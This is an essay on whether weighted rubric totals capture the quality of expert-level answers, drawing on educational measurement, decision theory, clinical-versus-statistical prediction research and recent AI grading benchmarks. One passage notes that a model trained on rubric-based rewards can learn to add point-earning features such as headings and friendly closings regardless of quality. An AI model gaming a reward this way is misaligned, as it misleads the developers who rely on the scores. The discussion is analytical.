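# Whether Separately Rated Attributes Capture the Overall Quality of Expert-Level Answers

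## What it means for attribute scores to capture quality

A long answer to a professional question, such as a lawyer's memo, a doctor's advice or a student's exam essay, usually has no answer key, so somebody has to judge it. A grader can read the whole answer and give it a single overall rating, which teachers of writing call a holistic score and medical examiners call a global rating. A grader can also score separate attributes, such as correctness, completeness and clarity, and add up the results. Graders who add up scores usually work from a rubric, a list of attributes or more specific criteria with points attached, written before grading starts. Schools and universities have used rubrics for decades, and AI developers now use them to test and train their systems. These developers now have a practical reason to ask an old question in educational measurement, whether the total is a good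 stand-in for the quality of the answer as a whole.

The question is hardest for expert-level answers, which already meet the basic requirements and differ in depth and judgement. In an invented example, a company's supplier keeps delivering late, and the company asks whether it can terminate the contract now. The rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. Answer A meets nine of them. It quotes the termination clause, works out the notice period, estimates the damages, lists the next steps, and advises the company to terminate at once. Answer B meets only seven, because it has no damages estimate, no summary, and nothing on where to send the notice. But B points out, as A does not, that the company accepted late deliveries for a year without complaint and may have given up its right to terminate over them, at least for now. If so, terminating at once would put the company itself in breach.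 A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.7, but practitioners who read both prefer B.

### The weighted sum

The arithmetic behind those two scores is a weighted sum. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, write it for a rubric of $K$ criteria as

$$s=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k v_k,\qquad w_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k=1,$$

where $v_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. In the contract case every weight is 0.1. Their own illustration is cruder than A and B: with equal weights, an answer that gets the capital of France wrong can outscore one that correctly names Paris, because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing.

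The obvious fix is to give the decisive criterion more weight. If it counts $w$ and the other nine count 1 each, A scores $9/(9+w)$ and B scores $(6+w)/(9+w)$, so B scores higher when $w$ exceeds 3. The example is therefore evidence against equal weights, but not against weighted sums in general. However, whoever writes the rubric has to know in advance which criterion will be decisive and give it much more weight than the others.

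Real rubrics do use unequal weights. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, published 1,100 questions in law and finance, which 182 professionals based on their own work. Each question has its own rubric of 10 to 30 criteria, with whole-number weights from −10 to +10 (never zero). Negative weights mark things a good answer should not contain. Each criterion must be atomic, which means that it tests exactly one aspect of the answer, and a grader must be able to settle it with a yes or a no. Criteria must not repeat one another, and between them they should cover every aspect of a perfect response. The score of one answer is

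$$s=\frac{\sum_i w_i I_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i},$$

with $I_i=1$ when criterion $i$ is true of the answer. Penalties reduce the top of the fraction and leave the bottom alone, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and triggers no penalty scores 1, and a bad enough answer scores below zero.

In one of the legal questions, a New Hampshire lawyer asks how to defend a client before trial. The client had used his phone to film a police officer who searched his house without a warrant, and now faces a felony wiretapping charge because the video has sound. Some of the rubric looks like this:

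| What the grader checks for | Weight |
|---|---|
| Cites *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a federal appeals decision on recording the police | +10 |
| Argues for dismissal if the indictment does not plead a knowing mental state | +9 |
| Notes that the search may have been illegal without a warrant | +6 |
| Suggests taking the arguments to the prosecutor before filing a motion | +3 |
| Mentions *State v. Gerring* | a deduction |

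This rubric is careful and far more specific than "correctness: 4 out of 5", but three separate criteria worth 8 points each reward nearly the same observation, that the officer had no reasonable expectation of his words staying private, despite the rule against repetition. Most of the positive weights also lie between 7 and 10. In PRBench's scheme, a weight of 8 or more marks something *essential*, without which the response fails to address the question adequately. In the formula, however, a response that misses an essential point loses only that criterion's points, and other points can make up the loss. Measurement specialists call this compensation, and every sum allows it. If the contract rubric gave the decisive issue the maximum of 10 and the other nine criteria 8 each, A would score 72/82, about 0.88, and B 58/82, about 0.71, which is almost the same result as with equal weights.

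### Comparing whole answers

In comparative judgement, many graders each compare pairs of whole answers without using criteria and pick the better one in each pair. A statistical model then turns their choices into a scale. The idea goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. According to *Is GPT-4 Alone Sufficient for Automated Essay Scoring?* (2024), advocates regard this choice as more intuitive for graders than rubric scoring and point to highly reliable results, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly. A hundred answers make 4,950 pairs, although in practice graders judge only some of them.

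The usual model is the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a latent score $\theta$, a number that nobody observes directly, and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two such scores:

$$P(\text{B beats A})=\frac{e^{\theta_B}}{e^{\theta_A}+e^{\theta_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_B-\theta_A)}}.$$

If B's latent score is 0.8 higher than A's, the chance that a grader picks B is $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or about 69%. Analysts mostly do the reverse and estimate the gap from graders' choices. If 75 of 100 practitioners choose B over A, the odds are three to one, so the estimated gap is $\ln 3$, about 1.1. If a third answer, C, also beats B by three to one, the model puts C about 2.2 above A and predicts that C would beat A nine times in ten, even if nobody has compared the two.

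That last step works only if a single scale underlies the choices. If graders prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of latent scores can reproduce the pattern. The scale also has no fixed zero. Adding 5 to every $\theta$ changes no prediction, so a latent score shows where an answer stands relative to the others, but not whether any of them is good enough to send to a client. It also doesn't show why graders preferred one answer to another.

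### Where the loss can occur

When the sum of the attribute scores ranks answer A above answer B and experienced practitioners disagree with that ranking, the problem may be in the list of attributes, the scoring of each attribute, or the combining rule, which turns the separate scores into one verdict. Each problem needs a different fix, and people who argue about rubrics often have different problems in mind.

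In the contract case as described, the list of criteria is complete and the grader ticked every box correctly, so the whole loss comes from the rule for combining the ticks. If the rubric's author had not thought of the criterion about accepted late deliveries, A would meet all nine remaining criteria and B would meet six. No set of positive weights could then put B ahead, because A would meet every criterion that B meets and three more. Gaps in the list are so serious because no arithmetic on the ticks can distinguish two answers that get identical ticks but differ in quality. In PRBench's quality check, independent experts judged 93.9% of the criteria to be justified, which is good evidence about the criteria included but much weaker evidence that none are missing.

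Loss can also occur in the scoring. For example, a criterion may be present but vaguely worded ("considers whether the company may terminate"), and the grader may tick it for A, whose discussion is confident and on topic. A halo effect, in which a general impression colours the scores for separate attributes, would also favour A. Even atomic yes-or-no criteria leave room for this. When two experts applied PRBench rubrics to the same AI answers, their Cohen's kappa was 0.59, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

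Unequal weights fix only some of the combining rule's failures. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that a weighted sum assumes that criteria contribute "independently and linearly". In the contract case, a precise damages estimate helps the client if the advice is sound, but if the answer wrongly recommends termination, the same estimate may make the client more confident in a mistake. The criterion would then need a positive weight in one answer and a negative weight in the other, which a fixed weight cannot provide. A rule with conditions can handle this ("count the estimate only if the recommendation is sound"), but it is no longer a plain weighted sum.

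Something close to answer A has occurred in practice. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and machines grade legal answers, describes a test from *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) that used the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears public procurement disputes. An AI grader that had the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three AI-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. The AI grader may have credited reasoning that did not deserve it, or it may have scored most of the parts fairly under criteria that let those parts outweigh the errors. Nagl notes that nobody tested whether defining such errors in advance, and attaching a deduction or a lower grade to them, would have caught them.

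### Three claims about the sum

"Attribute scores capture quality" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often gets quoted in support of another.

The weakest claim is that the sum of the attribute scores predicts overall ratings across a wide range of answers. This would be unsurprising, because almost any sensible list of attributes will roughly sort a mix of hopeless, mediocre and excellent answers.

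A stronger claim is that the sum correctly orders answers that are all strong. This does not follow, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that overall quality equals the rubric score plus something the rubric misses, that the two are unrelated, and that the missed part has a standard deviation of 0.1. In a mixed pile where rubric scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the correlation between rubric score and quality is $0.25/\sqrt{0.25^2+0.1^2}$, about 0.93. Now keep only answers of similar standing, with rubric scores that vary by 0.05. The correlation falls to about 0.45, although the rubric is the same and misses exactly as much as before. A study that reports 0.93 on the mixed pile has not shown that the rubric can choose between A and B. (The numbers are made up, but the effect is an ordinary one, which statisticians call restriction of range.)

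The strongest claim is that the sum of attribute scores is safe to use as a training target. Developers do use such sums as rewards that a model learns to increase, known as rubric-based rewards. A sum could rank today's strong answers perfectly and still fail as a reward, because training produces new answers selected for scoring well. If headings and friendly closings earn points, a model can learn to add them, regardless of how they related to quality in the answers first used to check the rubric. A sum that fails under training may still be a good way to grade answers that weren't optimised against it.

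### The problem of the yardstick

All three claims compare the sum with "overall quality", which nobody can measure without relying on somebody's judgement. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares lawyers' rubric scores with the same lawyers' choices between answers, and points out that each method of evaluation is itself a definition of quality, so neither can be the standard for judging the other. This also applies to the preference of the practitioners who chose B. Their preference is strong evidence, especially since they can give a reason for it, but a defender of the rubric may fairly ask whether they would also have preferred B if its only advantage had been better writing.

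Researchers have worked around this in several ways. One is to measure how far raters agree. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, while that of the average of all 17 was 0.96. On the standard theory of test scores, even a flawless measure of quality would correlate with one such professor's grades at no more than the square root of 0.58, roughly 0.76. So a modest correlation between a rubric total and a single expert's rating does not by itself show that the rubric misses anything. Nor does high agreement prove that raters are judging quality, because they may all be responding to the same surface feature, such as length. Correlation also ignores whether grades are too high or too low overall. As Nagl observes, if a grader gives every script three points too many, the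 grades still correlate perfectly with the right ones, and the ranking is unaffected, but the error can change who passes.

Outside outcomes, which look more objective, are most useful where quality is least in dispute. Where a question has a verifiable answer, researchers can check whether a method ranks correct responses above incorrect ones. In mathematics education, they have also compared comparative judgement results with ordinary exam marks. Outcomes are a poor test in law. Researchers could check whether graders favour the winning side's brief, but good briefs lose when the facts are against them. In the contract case, a client who follows answer A might never hear from the supplier's lawyers, whether or not the answer was good.

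The remaining option is to create a known difference in quality and see which method recovers it. In JudgmentBench, a model wrote answers meant to be excellent, good or intermediate on six dimensions, including analytical depth and judgement, and lawyers then judged them. Such an experiment can show that a method detects the known difference, but not that this difference is the one that matters in practice. The better answers may also stand out for other reasons, and in JudgmentBench they were nearly always longer. All six dimensions also varied together, so the lawyers never saw a pair designed like A and B, where one answer is more complete and the other has better judgement.

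### The positions

Supporters of adding up attribute scores hold that experts can state what makes an answer good, and that a well-written list of criteria with sensible weights gives a total that is accurate enough and, unlike an overall impression, can be inspected. Opponents hold that experienced readers can recognise what distinguishes the best expert work, such as insight, judgement and the way its parts fit together, but cannot fully list these qualities before seeing the answer. Others take a middle position, keeping the criteria but modifying the method, for example by revising the list after seeing real answers, letting a fundamental error cap the total, or reserving a limited share of the points for an overall judgement with written reasons.

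## The case for adding up attribute scores

The case for adding up attribute scores rests on decision theory and on studies that compared simple sums with experts' overall judgements. In decision theory, a sum can reproduce a person's preferences exactly only under a strict condition, which many real preferences don't meet. The studies matter more, because sums often did well even when the condition wasn't met.

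### When a sum is exact

The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave the standard account in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). An additive value function scores an option as

$$V(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,v_k(x_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the option's level on attribute $k$, the function $v_k$ turns that level into a value, and $w_k$ is the attribute's weight. Each $v_k$ may be curved, so going from 2 to 3 on clarity can be worth more than going from 4 to 5.

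Such a function requires *mutual preferential independence*. Pick any group of attributes and hold all the others constant. The person's ranking of the combinations within the group must stay the same whatever levels the other attributes have. If at least three attributes matter, and the preferences are consistent and continuous, an additive value function exists exactly when this condition holds. (With only two attributes, the theory needs a further condition.)

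Suppose a client compares legal memos rated from 1 to 5 on research, practicality and clarity. Memo P has 5 for research and 3 for practicality, and memo Q has 3 and 5. If both have 5 for clarity, the client prefers Q, because she can act on it. If both have 1 for clarity, she prefers P, because she can't follow the practical advice anyway and her lawyer can at least use the citations. In each comparison the two memos are equally clear, so clarity adds the same amount to both totals and cancels out. Her first preference then requires

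$$w_r v_r(5)+w_p v_p(3)\;<\;w_r v_r(3)+w_p v_p(5),$$

and her second requires the opposite. No weights and no curves can satisfy both, although she always wants more of every attribute.

Showing that attributes interact is not enough to refute additive scoring. Some apparent interactions still allow a sum to rank answers correctly. If quality equals accuracy multiplied by clarity, the logarithm of quality is the sum of their logarithms, so a sum with logarithmic $v_k$ ranks the answers perfectly. Other interactions disappear when the rubric's author redefines the attributes. The client's preferences might become additive if "practicality" and "clarity" were replaced by a single attribute, whether she can follow the advice.

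### Why a sum is often close anyway

A sum can rank most options correctly even when preferential independence fails. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) describes a 1961 experiment by Yntema and Torgerson. The experimenters showed people ellipses that varied in size, eccentricity and grayness, and gave each ellipse a value of $ij+kj+ik$, where $i$, $j$ and $k$ are its levels on the three dimensions. Preferential independence fails here because the order of two ellipses with the same $k$ can depend on what $k$ is. An ellipse with $i=1$ and $j=6$ is worth less than one with $i=j=3$ when $k=1$ (13 versus 15), but more when $k=5$ (41 versus 39). An equally weighted sum of the three dimensions still correlated 0.97 with the true values.

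A little algebra explains the result. Write each level as the average $\mu$ plus a deviation, so that $i=\mu+a$, $j=\mu+b$ and $k=\mu+c$. Then

$$ij+kj+ik=3\mu^2+2\mu(a+b+c)+(ab+bc+ac).$$

The middle term is an ordinary sum, and only the last term is interaction. If the three dimensions vary independently with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the correlation between the sum and the true value is $2\mu/\sqrt{4\mu^2+\sigma^2}$. For whole-number ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5, $\mu$ is 3 and $\sigma^2$ is 2, so the correlation is 0.97. The sum does well because each dimension always helps, and the other two only change how much it helps. In a crossover interaction, where an attribute helps some answers and harms others, the middle term can be zero and the sum can be uncorrelated with the true value.

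Under the same formula, the correlation rises to 0.998 if all the ratings are 4 or 5, in equal numbers, because any smooth function is nearly linear over a short range. This supports adding up scores when comparing strong answers, since this type of interaction matters less there, although a missing attribute matters more, as the earlier arithmetic showed. The argument doesn't cover abrupt effects, such as a wrong recommendation that makes the rest of the advice worthless.

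Weights also matter less than people who argue about them tend to assume. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, $X+2Y$ and $2X+Y$ still correlate 0.80. If X and Y correlate 0.5, which is plausible for attributes of the same answer, the correlation between the two sums rises to about 0.93. Dawes borrows the term "flat maximum" for the fact that weights near the best ones produce almost the same output as the best ones.

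Adding has a statistical advantage too, which follows from a formula in one of Dawes's footnotes. Suppose that $M$ standardised ratings each correlate $r$ with quality and $\bar r$ with one another. Their sum correlates with quality at

$$\frac{Mr}{\sqrt{M+M(M-1)\bar r}}.$$

If ten ratings each correlate 0.3 with quality and 0.2 with one another, their total correlates 0.57 with quality. However, if a halo effect makes the ratings repeat one overall impression, so that they correlate 0.6 with one another but still only 0.3 with quality, the total's correlation with quality is about 0.38, little higher than a single rating's.

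### Sums against expert judgement

The psychologist Paul Meehl began the empirical debate with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He reviewed studies that compared skilled people's judgement with formulas as ways of combining the same kinds of information, such as test scores and grades. The formulas predicted outcomes better. In a 1996 preface that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that later studies had overwhelmingly found the same result, and he pointed to a review of 136 of them.

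*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinical judgement on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In more than half of the studies, formulas had no substantial advantage. Even when the two methods are equally accurate, a formula is the better choice for grading because it takes less effort to apply and is easier to check.

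Meehl's comparison mostly concerned formulas with weights fitted to past outcomes, but a rubric's author rarely has past outcomes to use. Dawes asked how well a formula works without fitted weights. He gathered five examples and compared several ways of choosing the weights. The validities below are correlations between predictions and actual values.

| What people predicted | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases | Best-fitting weights |
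|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

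The "model of the judges" is a weighted sum fitted to the judges' predictions, so it approximates how they weigh the variables on average. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan generated the random weights by fixing only the direction of each weight (higher grades count in favour, for instance) and drawing its size at random, 10,000 times per example. For equal weights, they put all the variables on a common scale and added them.

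Equal weights predicted better than the judges in every row. They also predicted new cases better than regression in three of the four rows that allow the comparison. The exception is the first row, where the researchers had 861 patients and only 11 test scores. According to Dawes, fitted weights are too unstable to beat equal ones when there are fewer than 15 or 20 cases per variable. A rubric author with ten criteria and a handful of graded answers has far fewer cases than that.

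Few of the individual judges behind these averages did better than equal weights. Five of the 29 clinicians in the first row did, but none did better than the best-fitting formula. In the Illinois study, no judge did better than equal weights. Dawes knew of one published exception to the related finding that models of judges outperform the judges themselves. In that study, loan officers predicting bankruptcies were right 74% of the time and models of them 72%, but a reanalysis with rescaled variables reversed the result. Predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were right 80% of the time.

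Dawes explains the pattern by saying that people are much better at selecting and coding information than at integrating it. As evidence, he cites a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. All the patients later died, so Einhorn could compare both kinds of rating with survival time. The correlations between overall severity and survival time were virtually zero, and some ran in the wrong direction. The features that the same doctors had coded did predict survival time when Einhorn combined them in a regression.

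In Einhorn's study, doctors' attribute ratings held information that their overall ratings lost. But by Dawes's account, a regression combined the attribute ratings, using weights derived from survival data. The study therefore doesn't show that a rubric's author who set the weights in advance would have recovered that information.

Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of employees and students. Formula predictions had an average correlation of 0.44 with job performance, against 0.28 for experts' overall judgements. For grade point averages, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.48. The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and in many cases had more information than the formula used. The formulas' advantage was smaller for promotion and similar advancement (0.42 against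 0.36) and for academic outcomes other than grades (0.47 against 0.46). Both of these gaps disappeared when the researchers applied their strictest correction for testing formulas on the same sample they were fitted to. In one sample of only 38 graduate students, faculty ratings predicted better than the formula, 0.74 against 0.54.

According to Kuncel and colleagues, the most likely reason for the gap is inconsistency. A judge gives past achievements great weight for one candidate and little for the next, and these departures from the judge's usual policy mostly add error. Earlier research they cite found that what judges know beyond a linear formula typically adds little or nothing to prediction. This explanation weakens the case for adding up scores, because it suggests that averaging several people's overall judgements, as Kuncel and colleagues recommend, would recover much of the loss.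 Comparative judgement also combines the judgements of many graders, so the classic finding that one expert's overall verdict predicts poorly is weaker evidence against a large panel's ranking.

### Criteria that people can check

Another practical argument for adding up attribute scores is that people can see how a total was reached and challenge a specific weight. A practitioner who sees a score of 0.9 for answer A in the contract case can look up the decisive criterion, find that it counts for a tenth of the total, and demand a higher weight. With an unexplained 7 out of 10, she can only say that she disagrees. Dawes recalls that in 1970 he proposed a point system for dividing fellowship cuts among departments at the University of Oregon. Colleagues told him, "you can't systemize human judgment." Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it had found cuts based on intuition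 politically and ethically impossible.

Written weights also let outsiders find mistakes. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, had an AI model play five experts for each task and vote on which criteria were essential. In 10 of 48 rubrics by human experts, more of the score went to the criteria that the panel considered less essential. A simulated panel is weak grounds for overruling real experts, but nobody could run this check on overall ratings alone. Aich and colleagues also calculate how much of the full score an answer can keep if it fails one core criterion and meets all the others. With ten equal weights the result is 0.9, which is answer A's score. The flat maximum doesn't solve this problem, because poor weights may hardly change the ranking of a hundred varied answers and still let one with a serious failure pass.

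Supporters also point out that graders who share a rubric can agree closely. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this with 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Two low-cost AI models, each at three settings of reasoning effort, served as six graders. Each graded eight sets of answers three times, which produced 3,456 grades. Among the six sets that AI models had written, differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between graders explained only 0.2%. More expensive graders gave nearly the same marks. The graders also did not seem to reward length for its own sake, since one model's answers were more than twice as long as the other's but averaged almost the same score.

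For twelve of the questions, Lin then removed parts of the rubric and measured agreement again, using a coefficient that is 1 when graders are interchangeable. The coefficient was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer, so the criteria had added nothing measurable to agreement. When Lin removed the official answer too, the coefficient fell to 0.628 and the scores rose. The agreement therefore came mainly from the official answer, which expert-level questions usually lack. Only six of the 24 questions had more than one criterion, so the study tested the effect of sharing a standard more than the effect of adding up scores.

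The essays are closer to expert-level answers, and the graders found almost no differences among them. The six essays on each question scored within 0.04 of one another, even under a rubric with 26 levels. Lin had no human markers, so he couldn't tell whether the essays were equally good or the graders were unable to separate them.

Even perfect agreement among graders wouldn't show that the total score captures overall quality. Measurement specialists distinguish *reliability*, whether repeated grading gives the same result, from *validity*, whether the result means what its users take it to mean. If a hundred graders apply the contract rubric flawlessly, all of them will give A 0.9 and B 0.7, an order that practitioners reject. Reliability is still necessary, because scores that change with the grader can't track quality closely. Lin acknowledges that graders can agree and all be wrong,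 and for that reason checked that official answers received nearly full marks and empty ones zero. Those checks rule out gross failure at the two ends of the scale, but they can't show that two good answers are in the right order.

### From predicting outcomes to judging answers

The classic studies compared sums with expert judgements by how well each predicted outcomes such as survival times, grades and bankruptcies. A legal memo usually has no such outcome, so the best available standard may be practitioners' overall judgement. If that judgement defines quality, a sum can't predict quality better than the judgement itself, so the classic studies can't show that a sum is the better measure.

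Supporters of adding up scores can reply by citing the fourth row of Dawes's table, where the outcome was an overall judgement. Faculty members at Oregon rated students they had come to know, with between five and six raters per student on average. An equally weighted sum of test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated 0.48 with those ratings, while the admissions committee's rating correlated 0.19. A sum can therefore predict a later panel's judgement better than an earlier committee's judgement does. But the committee's correlation could include only 23 of the 111 students. The committee also had not seen the students' work, which the faculty had seen, whereas practitioners who compare two memos have all the work in front of them.

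The low correlations are also a problem. A correlation of 0.48 was enough to win the contest, but it accounts for only about 23% of the variation. A dean complained to Dawes that the formula correlated only 0.4 with later ratings and the committee 0.2, and that "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that 16% of the variation is better than 4%, and that much of the rest probably can't be predicted, since careers depend on luck. That is a good answer for predicting the future of twenty-year-old students, but a weaker one for grading a finished memo, where low accuracy may mean that the grader has missed something visible on the page.

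The ellipse experiment partly answers this objection, because it didn't ask people to predict the future. They saw each ellipse and learned its true value after every trial, yet their estimates correlated 0.84 with the true values, while simple addition reached 0.97. People evidently combine information poorly even when they can see all of it. But the experimenters computed the true value from only three listed features, so the list was complete by design. Opponents of rubrics dispute that a rubric's list of attributes is complete.

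Dawes also argues that a sum makes sense where nobody can measure the outcome. His example is a graduate's eventual professional fulfilment, which an admissions committee can't define precisely and couldn't observe for another twenty years. The committee can still be fairly sure that ability and past achievement are positively related to fulfilment, and the table suggests that knowing this is most of what it needs to build a useful sum. The alternative is intuition, which can't be checked against the outcome either.

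In 1974 the Denver police department wanted a new type of bullet, and civil liberties and minority groups objected. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, then had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on three dimensions: stopping an attacker from firing back, the risk of serious injury, and the risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the dimensions equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it. The procedure worked without any agreed measure of a good bullet. But a bullet that is better on every dimension gets the highest total under any positive weights. Answers A and B are a harder case because A does better on three criteria and B on one, so the verdict depends on how much that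 one counts.

Another objection is that the classic studies credit formulas with much of what experts contributed. Doctors recognised the features in Einhorn's biopsies, and ballistics experts rated Denver's bullets. Dawes agrees entirely. He thinks a formula can't replace the expert in deciding what to look for, and that expertise consists mainly of knowing this. He cites research on chess, where a grandmaster considers no more moves than a lesser expert but knows which ones to consider. Defenders of adding up scores reply that experts should use their insight to choose the criteria and rate the answers, and that only the combination of ratings should be mechanical. An expert rating whether an answer "identifies the issue that decides the case" can use everything she knows. This is a strong reply to people who think that rubrics exclude judgement, but it also concedes a lot to them, because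 it makes the total only as good as the expert who wrote the criteria and the one who rated the answer.

The classic studies also used the same cues for every case. Every applicant had test scores and grades, and decades of records showed whether a higher value on each was a good or bad sign. A legal rubric may have thirty criteria that apply to a single question and that nobody has ever checked against anything. Defenders of adding up scores can answer that equal weights require knowing only whether each criterion counts for or against an answer, which an expert usually knows without past data. Where differences in weight seem important, Kuncel and colleagues suggest that several experts set the weights and average the results. All the answers to one question are also scored on the same list, so they are compared as consistently as applicants are. These replies address the weights but give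 much less assurance that the list is complete, because an admissions office can learn from experience what its usual cues leave out, while nobody has that experience with a question written last week.

Supporters also have a reply to cases like A and B, where the sum picks the wrong answer. One such case proves little until somebody counts how often overall judgement picks the wrong one. Dawes saw a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor drop a formula for diagnosing neurosis or psychosis because it made obvious errors, although it had done better than clinicians attempting the same task. Anyone can check a formula's result against the case, so its mistakes are easier to see than an expert's, which look like opinions. Dawes adds that overriding the sum for one applicant with a special talent means rejecting another, who may have had an equal talent that nobody looked for. The same caution applies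 to a grader who lifts B above A for its insight without searching the other answers for theirs. Supporters can still cap the total for fatal errors, since a cap is also a mechanical rule. The classic studies don't cover a model trained to raise the sum, because nobody had optimized the ellipses or the biopsies to score well.

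## The case that expert quality escapes a fixed list

Defenders of adding up scores let experts choose the criteria. Holists, who think a grader should judge an answer as a whole, reply that experts can't finish choosing them before reading the answer. The education researcher Royce Sadler has made this case in most detail. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) covers essays, designs, clinical consultations and other student work on tasks that have no single correct response. It leaves out tasks where the criteria cover everything that matters to quality, such as devising a method for solving a class of technical problems, where the grader may need to know only whether the method is effective, efficient and robust. For the other tasks, Sadler claims that scoring preset criteria and combining the scores would often produce a different grade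 from judging the whole, even if graders made no mistakes with either method.

### Six anomalies in grading by criteria

Sadler supports this with six anomalies, which he discussed with university teachers and refined in response. He doesn't count how often each one occurs.

Markers are supposed to score each criterion and then calculate the grade, but most read the work once, form a view of the whole while noticing particular strengths and faults, and fill in the criterion scores afterwards. Sadler quotes a 1963 book on writing research that describes novice markers deciding the total from their general impression and then dividing up the points to match.

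The second anomaly is that the total of the criterion scores can disagree with the marker's overall judgement. A marker may consider work brilliant even though it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre even though it does well on all of them. Teachers usually trust their overall judgement more, so they often adjust the criterion scores until the formula gives the grade they think the work deserves. Sadler argues that brilliant work can't get the top grade from a sum of scores unless it excels on every criterion, but this is true only where the top grade requires nearly full marks. At English universities a first-class mark usually starts at 70 out of 100, so work can earn one despite considerable weaknesses on some criteria. Mediocre work with high scores throughout is a more serious problem, because its total stays high whatever positive weights are used.

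Both anomalies also affect how to read studies of rubrics. If a marker works backwards from the overall grade, the total of the attribute scores will match it almost perfectly, but that isn't evidence that separately rated attributes capture quality. A fair test needs attribute scores from people who haven't already decided on an overall grade.

In the third anomaly, a marker can say exactly what makes a piece of work stand out, but that feature isn't on the list of criteria. Sadler calls this an emergent criterion, because it becomes relevant only when somebody reads the work. A teacher who publishes a list of criteria has in effect promised to use no others, so she must either ignore something crucial or break the promise. A grader in the contract case would face the same choice if the rubric omitted the accepted late deliveries and answer B raised them.

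The fourth anomaly is that criteria that looked distinct on paper overlap during marking. After scoring the first few, a marker may find that they have already covered nearly everything significant in the work. The fifth is that teachers use different lists for the same kind of work, and few people ask whether these lists would lead to the same grades. Published rubrics for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 from existing lists and could have found more. Any usable rubric therefore leaves out most of them, possibly including the ones that matter for a particular essay.

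The last anomaly is that markers often agree on the overall grade but disagree about the criteria. Sadler attributes some of this to arithmetic, since many combinations of scores produce a middling total. Two markers can therefore score the criteria differently and still reach the same total, so their agreement is weak evidence that either of them scored the criteria correctly.

Sadler proposes instead that the grader read the whole work, notice which features matter, decide how good it is, and only then name the criteria that explain the decision. These criteria can differ from one piece of work to the next. To make this fair to students, Sadler wants them to learn the same skill by judging one another's work and an anonymous answer by their teacher, giving reasons after each judgement.

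Sadler concludes that the holistic judgement is truer because it is "fuller". It can take in criteria that the list omits and ways in which criteria affect each other. But a judge who considers more can still be less accurate if she weighs it differently each time. Kuncel and colleagues thought this inconsistency was the most likely reason why formulas were more accurate than experts. Sadler answers that such research hardly applies to grading, because rubric criteria are not measured variables, their weights are discretionary, and there is no independent outcome to test the formula against. He is right that there is no such outcome, but its absence also prevents holists from showing that their grades are truer. Sadler accepts that only further subjective judgements can check a holistic grade, and says that the faults of preset criteria don't by themselves justify holistic grading.

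### Tacit knowledge and comparison

Some of what Sadler's markers respond to may be impossible to put on any list. Sadler relies on the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *Personal Knowledge* introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, which people use but can't fully state. Polanyi's best-known example is riding a bicycle. Cyclists keep their balance by steering into a fall according to a physical rule that hardly any of them could state, and learning the rule wouldn't teach anybody to ride. Polanyi thought that connoisseurs' judgement was similar, and that people pass it on through example and shared practice. If so, an experienced lawyer may see that a memo shows poor judgement without being able to write a criterion that would let a novice see it. However, a physicist can write down the cyclist's rule, and somebody who studies an expert's decisions may likewise be able to explain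 what she is responding to, even when she can't.

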